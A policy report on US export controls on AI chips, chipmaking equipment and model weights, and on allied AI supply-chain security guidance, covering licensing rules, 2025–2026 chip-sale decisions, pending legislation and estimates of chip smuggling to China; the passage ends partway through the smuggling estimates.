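# Export Controls and AI Supply-Chain Security as Means of Slowing Rival AI Development

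## What export controls and security guidance each do

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission to transfer items, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Congress enacted the first comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Since 2018 the US government has increasingly used that system to restrict China's supply of advanced computer chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the aim is to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones.

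Cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies publish guidance on protecting AI systems from theft, copying and tampering. Unlike export controls, this guidance is mostly voluntary for AI companies and their suppliers. It complements export controls because a state that trails in AI can obtain capability from abroad in several ways, and licence rules cover only some of them.

### What a developer needs, and five ways to get it from abroad

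Building a leading AI model takes chips, data, algorithmic insights and skilled people. The chips are processors that perform many calculations at once, and developers run thousands of them in data centres. The data is largely text and code, much of it from the public internet. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a model's internal layout or a method of filtering its training data. Developers find them through expensive experiments, and the people who ran the experiments know the results. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

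China has less of some of these than the United States. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told a House committee that China was weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Chips are the easiest of the four needs to control, since they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. For example, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

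The most direct way to acquire foreign capability is to buy chips. If the rules forbid the sale, a buyer may still get them through diversion, in which chips are delivered to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful. A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foundry (a contract chip factory) outside China to make it.

A company can instead rent computing power through remote access, using chips in a third country's data centre over a network, so that no hardware reaches China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened controls on sales to China. Until November 2026, it appeared legal for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying, although US officials now maintain that a 2023 rule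 had already prohibited some of these rentals.

The third route is theft, either through an employee or through a break-in to a company's network. Stolen know-how can spare a developer years of experiments, but its engineers must still work out how to apply it and then train a model. Stolen weights are already a trained model, and Mahmood points out that whoever obtains them can run or adapt them immediately without paying for training.

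A rival can also copy a model without entering anyone's network through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival opens accounts with the company that runs the stronger model, sends the model questions in bulk and uses the answers as training data. Distillation is common and has many permitted uses. The dispute is over copiers who open accounts under false identities and break the provider's terms of service.

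The last route is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. This requires no theft or deception, and there is no sale for a government to license. A January 2025 US control on model weights applied only to closed models, and the government repealed it in November 2026.

### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls that matter most for AI. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's current authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

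An exporter begins by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code based on its type and technical performance. In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. According to a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out themselves or request an official ruling. Items under BIS's authority that the list does not describe are classified as EAR99, and are mostly low-technology consumer goods.

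Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's code and also on where the item is going, who will use it and what for. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. An exporter may also need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, with goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. The BIS brochure *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls* warns that even an EAR99 item can require a licence if the destination is under embargo or the end use is prohibited.

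BIS can also act without a general rule, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter that requires a licence for named items. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. A government can thus impose and lift a control within months, and may trade it away for something unrelated to AI.

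An application goes first to Commerce, which has nine days to decide it, return it, ask for more information or pass it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it stays silent Commerce may treat it as having no objection. Disagreements go up through two committees of officials to a board of cabinet secretaries, and from there to the President. The agencies must finish within 90 days, though a request for information can stop the clock and the President has no deadline. (This is the procedure as Fergusson and colleagues described it in June 2021.)

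The outcome of a licence application often depends on the review policy that BIS has announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that what news reports often call a chip "ban" is a licence requirement combined with a presumption of denial. BIS has confirmed that it can still approve an application under that presumption.

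A change in license review policy can therefore matter as much as a change to the list. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. In its notice, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The presumption of denial stayed in place for most other cases involving Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (the "restricted countries" from here on).

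Exporters who break the rules risk prosecution, and the 2018 Act sets a criminal penalty of up to $1 million, 20 years in prison or both for each violation. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling its tools to a Chinese military university and paid about $213 million in penalties. But many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, but the requirement still limits a seller's liability for what happens to the goods later.

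### Deemed exports and foreign-made goods

Two extensions apply these rules to more than goods shipped out of the United States. The first is the deemed export. If a US company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer on a work visa who opens a controlled chip design in California may therefore trigger the same licence requirement as sending the design abroad. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 44% of which concerned Chinese nationals.

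The wide exemptions that BIS lists in *What is a deemed export?* cover US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees. They also cover fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and work that uses only public information. An algorithmic insight published in a journal is therefore not controlled, but the same insight could be if a company kept it secret and it met the technical description of a controlled item.

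The other extension covers goods made abroad. Section 734.9 of the EAR, *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, brings a foreign-made item under US authority if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or an essential piece of plant equipment, that is itself such a product. The exporter has to check separately whether the particular sale needs a licence.

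The United States can restrict chip sales even when no American company is involved, because chip factories around the world use American tools and software. In December 2024, for example, it used such a rule to restrict Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The United States still needs its allies' cooperation. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own, but the national systems still differ.

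### Who writes the security guidance, and for whom

Most US guidance comes from three bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises civilian government and industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning that other agencies refer to.

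Security agencies often publish guidance with allies. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI joined agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in issuing security advice on running AI systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, from March 2026, lists partners from eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which were not part of the 2024 advice. The AI supply chain here means the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that an organisation uses to build an AI system.

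The security guidance is advisory, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no export law. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* "encourages" organisations to review the 2024 document and apply it as applicable. The March 2026 text, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also published, lets each organisation choose its measures based on its own risk assessment.

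The agencies were also addressing a different problem from BIS. They wrote chiefly for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems and would suffer if an attacker stole their data, corrupted a system or took it offline. Slowing a rival state is not among the stated aims. The two purposes overlap somewhat, because a developer that protects its weights from criminals also makes them harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal. But a hospital that secures a purchased model against tampering protects its patients and probably has no effect on China's progress in AI.

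The distinction between binding rules and voluntary security advice is not absolute. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI, but Mahmood testified that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon had not published it, had no deadline to do so and could apply it only to its own contractors. The January 2026 chip rule goes further by making security practices a condition of sale for exporters seeking case-by-case review. An exporter must show that its Chinese customer has adequate physical security and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, by which a seller establishes who its customers are and who owns or controls them.

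### The case for combining them, and the case against

Mahmood's testimony comes closest to a full statement of the argument for treating export controls and security as one policy. It can be put in three steps:

1. Export controls raise the price of acquiring AI capability lawfully, whether in money, delay or quality.
2. A rival facing that higher price turns to theft, copying or evasion.
3. Controls therefore hold only if companies and governments guard those routes too.

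The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) justified export controls by arguing that innovating faster than China would not be enough, because China subsidises its industries heavily and acquires foreign technology through theft and pressure. The committee wanted the United States to invest in innovation and also to deny and delay China's access to critical technologies.

The second step, that export controls drive rivals to steal model weights, is a causal claim that is easy to overstate. Mahmood argues that China's ambitions exceed its means, so it must increasingly compete by illegitimate methods. But a state may steal a valuable secret whether or not it can buy chips. If so, developers still have good reason to protect their weights, though the controls would not be the cause of the theft.

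The third step holds only to the extent that the other routes supply what the controls withhold, and some do this better than others. Stolen weights replace the chips needed to train a model but not those needed to run it for millions of users. Distillation makes it easier to catch up with an existing model, but the copier may still need plenty of computing power to build a better one. Smuggled or rented chips are the closest substitute because they provide the computing power that the controls were meant to deny.

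Opponents of the controls argue that cutting off American chips mainly speeds up the development of Chinese ones, because it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and deprives American firms of the revenue from supplying it. Some would rather sell to China and keep its developers dependent on American products. This worry is old. Since 1969, Congress has directed the government to consider whether a comparable product is available from another country before controlling it, because if one is, the control loses American exporters business and achieves little.

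Supporters answer that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. In 2014, well before the present controls, its government set out to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The disagreement is about how much sooner good Chinese chips will arrive because of the controls, and how much China's developers lose in the meantime. If the opponents are right, better security at American companies would not help much, since a chip designed and made in China does not depend on any of the five routes.

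### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the controls to chips designed to fall just below the first limits, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- **April 2024:** The NSA, CISA, the FBI and four allied countries published guidance on deploying AI systems securely.
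- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it.
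- **August 2025:** BIS approved sales to China of two reduced-performance chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.
- **November 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule extending controls to affiliates of listed companies.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips for China to case-by-case review.
- **March 2026:** Agencies from eight countries published guidance on AI supply-chain risks.
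- **June 2026:** The US government imposed a licence requirement on models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricted remote access by companies from restricted countries and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes.
- **December 2026:** The November rule was in force but still open for comment, with a deadline of 19 January 2027 according to the National Law Review (2026).

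## Controls on the sale of AI chips

### How a chip comes under control

BIS measures an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number in a calculation. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, it performs about twice as many operations per second, so its TPP is about the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest value.

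The controls of October 2022 set the limit on computing power at 4,800, but applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips, left their computing power largely intact, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. (The H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is a little over 19.) With a limit on TPP alone, a maker could sell several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to link together. Making a chip smaller does not lower its density. Since then a data-centre chip has come under control if it meets any of these tests:

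- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just short of all three thresholds. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, depending on the data format. But neither TPP nor density measures memory, and the H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a trained model).

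The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House committee on China, objected that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms could make, particularly in memory. He proposed a moving limit, set just above the best chip that China can produce in volume. American firms could still compete for Chinese customers, who would gain little that they could not buy at home. But officials would need a reliable and current estimate of Chinese production to set such a limit.

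### The January 2026 rule

The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the control limit. In January 2026, BIS moved such chips to an easier, case-by-case review but still required a licence. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were still barred from China in November 2026.

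The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this excludes designs made solely for export, so Nvidia could not get the easier review for another export-only chip like the H20. The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips that are already in a third country.

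Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from them. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. This limit is measured in total TPP and counts shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. A company that has sold a million H200s in the United States could therefore export up to 500,000.

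Every shipment must go through an independent laboratory that is headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the deal. The laboratory confirms the chip's performance figures, and may do so by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. The test shows that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but does not affect where the chip goes afterwards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on information about the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and submit the buyer's know-your-customer procedures. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, as well as users whose parent companies are headquartered there. The renting company must also keep listed and military users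 from accessing algorithms trained on the chips, and needs BIS's agreement to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

Morgan Lewis calls these terms a significant departure, because BIS had long held that giving someone remote access to computing power was not in itself an export. The rule requires a description of physical security but sets no minimum standard for it, and most of the evidence comes from the customer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. Inside China it can inspect a data centre only if Beijing cooperates, so the condition on model weights in particular would be hard to enforce.

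A 25% tariff accompanied the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that it applies to two narrow bands of chips entering the United States:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

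The chipmaker TSMC produces the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must be tested in the United States, so the importer pays the US tariff when they arrive there. The government uses this tariff to collect the 25% share of H200 sales that President Trump announced in December 2025. The tariff also applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers in allied countries. Chips for use in US data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies are exempt.

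### Licences and deliveries

Export licensing data is normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish the figures for these chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s, MI325Xs and similar chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

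The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31% of all the chips approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce answered that its licensing follows the January rule, including the security requirements it added.

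Reuters found in May 2026 that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy Nvidia's H200 chip but none had received any. Part of the delay was in Washington, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, Reuters reported.

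Deliveries then picked up. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from data-centre products of its Hopper generation that it had licences to export. The Hopper generation includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the money came from that chip, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Most of that stock cannot be part of the $2.4 billion, because 600,000 chips sold for that sum would be only $4,000 each.

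On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

For most of 2026, China's own government probably limited H200 deliveries more than Washington did, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Mayer Brown noted in January that Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. The US approvals therefore show what Washington was willing to let Chinese companies have, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power those companies gained.

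### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia and order chips there. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located.

In January 2025 BIS moved the part of this headquarters rule that covers the most powerful chips into the same section as the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could not be sure whether the older rule was still in force, because the two were now in the same section.

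The uncertainty lasted a year, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to it shortly before it ended. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision's practical effect was probably small, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

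The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the license requirement had applied throughout because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers products that contain the chips, such as servers.

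Companies that had read the 2025 announcement more broadly may therefore have broken the law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out that the guidance refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS intends to look at past sales. "Bona fide" operators of data centres that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice if they otherwise complied with the regulations, though Rosenbaum and Levitt observe that BIS did not define "bona fide". The guidance thus did more to stop new sales than to remove computing power that Chinese-owned companies had already installed abroad.

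Under the January rule, an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but under the headquarters rule, an application to send them to the same company's data centre in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. Both rules concern the delivery of hardware. BIS's November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips from someone else.

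### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

The headquarters rule depends on a company's country and covers only advanced chips. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, depends on whether a company's owners are on a restricted list, and the restrictions it passes down from those owners can cover many kinds of goods. Before that rule, a subsidiary legally separate from a company on the Entity List could buy freely unless BIS had listed it too, so a listed company could keep its supply open by buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

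Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company takes on its owners' restrictions if listed parties hold 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies. Listed parties are those on the Entity List, a list of military users and some of the Treasury's sanctions lists. BIS adds their stakes together, so in an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a third company bring it under the rule. A listed company that owns 40% of a business and controls its board does not bring it under the rule, because the test is based only on ownership.

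The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. China had introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and expanded them greatly that October. These metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the supply. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year and the United States suspended the rule from 10 November 2025.

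On 9 November 2026, BIS published an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension through 10 January 2027, without changing the rule, as the law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes. On the same day, Beijing extended its own suspension of new rare earth controls until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return when its suspension ends. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that exporters should still check ownership, because a listed owner remains a warning sign they have a duty to investigate.

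China can bargain with a second suspended measure, its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for wider chip controls. Manufacturers need these minerals to make semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

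The exchange weakens export control as a security measure. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to close an obvious gap, and that gap has stayed open for more than a year for reasons unrelated to whether listed companies were using it. The exchange also shows that China can retaliate in ways that hurt American industry, so any new restriction now risks cutting American factories off from materials they cannot easily replace. China's Commerce Ministry has already warned of countermeasures over the November 2026 rule on remote access.

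### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, but its factories need foreign machines. The most important are lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML leads that market. Many US controls on this equipment depend on which factory will use it, so an exporter may need a licence to supply a plant that makes advanced chips but not an older plant owned by the same company.

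Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the bill would restrict advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are a generation older than ASML's best. It would also apply to whole companies and their affiliates, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Supporters say such companies buy equipment for an older factory and then move it to an advanced one.

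Many of the machines come from allied countries, so the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. After that, the United States would impose its own on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Those companies could lose substantial sales. ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

By December the text had softened to require US permission for companies like ASML to service restricted machines already in China, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. An earlier version would have banned such servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban would have reduced what Chinese factories can make with equipment they already own. The effect of the softer version will depend on how often BIS grants permission.

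### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would let Congress review sales of advanced chips abroad, somewhat as it can review foreign arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, as Roll Call (2026) reported.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a version of the bill offered to the House in June, would require BIS to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The submission would include the quantity, the buyer and a certification that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services. Congress could then block the sale by a joint resolution, but the President could veto it, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that the President wanted. The bill's more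 certain effect would be publicity, since officials would have to defend every large licence before granting it.

The June text would allow no licences for the most powerful chips, meaning those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 falls below both thresholds, with a density of just over 19. Half of a Blackwell chip, sold as a separate product, would have a TPP under 21,000 but would probably be banned because of its density. The text would also cancel existing licences for all controlled chips and freeze new ones until the government had given Congress a strategy for AI competition with China.

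Mast's amendment would also let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without the usual licence. To qualify, they would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, remote access and the disposal of old chips, and pass a yearly audit or formally attest that they comply. They would also have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The exemption would give American operators a commercial reason to improve their own security, whereas the January rule requires sellers to describe a Chinese buyer's security.

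The Senate put both bills into its version of the annual defence authorisation act, together with the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips. In November the Trump administration was giving technical advice on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the consent needed to include the three bills in the final package. Eastland reported the next day that the bills had survived with few changes. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would now last at least 18 months. The January version had set a minimum of two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

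As of 4 December 2026, the final text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century, so the bills are likely to become law.

### Whether to sell

The main argument for selling is that controls help Chinese chipmakers gain market share. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument during months of lobbying before the January rule, and Trump relied on it when announcing the H200 decision, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. In a press release on the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers who build on Nvidia's chips also use its software, and switching later takes time and money.

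In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman expects the new bills to affect the chip industry the way a 1998 law he voted for affected the satellite industry. That law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. The comparison is weaker as long as Chinese chip factories depend on foreign machines, which is one reason supporters of chip controls also want the MATCH Act.

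David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and endorsed a post that said the bill was meant to limit Trump's authority over chip exports, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast replied that the criticism repeated Nvidia's lobbying points. He said Sacks was free to advise selling the H200, but that he himself advised against it.

Mast argues that chips sold for civilian use in China cannot be kept from military use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes Alibaba and Tencent as military companies, and Mast told a January hearing that private Chinese firms buy chips for work that ends up helping the armed forces. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first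 term, told the same hearing that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the policy and prevent later administrations from repeating it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three bills. In December 2025, she and Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department to disclose its H200 licences, almost a year before Mast published them.

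Moolenaar disputed the evidence behind Trump's decision to sell, which press reports had suggested was a reaction to advances in Huawei's chips. He argued in a letter, described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, that Huawei had made those advances with parts it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and would fall back once it had to rely on Chinese factories. On this view, total computing power matters more than the quality of any one chip, and large H200 sales would give China the computing power it lacks.

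Beijing held back most of the chips, although both sides had assumed that China would take them. Chinese companies clearly wanted them, since the applications covered 3.4 million. Beijing's restriction weakens the market-share argument, because American sales cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia if its government has decided against dependence and will enforce that decision. It also means that the military benefit Pottinger feared from the H200 has so far been small. But Beijing could change its mind, and the chips in Hong Kong are already outside the United States.

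The next dispute will probably be over selling Blackwell chips to China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the United States could do so in two or three years, when the chips are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The ban in the defence bill may have expired by then.

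## Smuggled chips and proposals to check where a chip is

American chips also reach China without a licence. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain, said the diversion happened at "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part.

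### How diversion works

Diversion usually begins with a sale that appears to need no licence. An intermediary in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips and names itself or another local firm as the end user. It then passes them on, often through other companies, to a buyer in China. Smugglers also use transshipment, sending goods through a third country so that the paperwork shows a harmless destination.

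The intermediary does not have to be a computer company. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for these patterns in procurement and shipping records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes three routes that C4ADS found. Some Chinese universities and research institutes bought chips from small local suppliers as part of larger equipment contracts. Other chips travelled through Vietnam, India or Malaysia. The largest quantities went through shell companies, which hide the real buyer. C4ADS could trace only $13.4 million of chips along the Asian shipping routes between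 2022 and 2025, far less than the sums in cases that prosecutors have brought.

Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips, so sellers in China can advertise them. Researchers have used those advertisements to estimate how large the trade is.

### How many chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study, estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

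Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first starts from court documents and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI lowered that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of the trade has been discovered. This gave a median of about 530,000.

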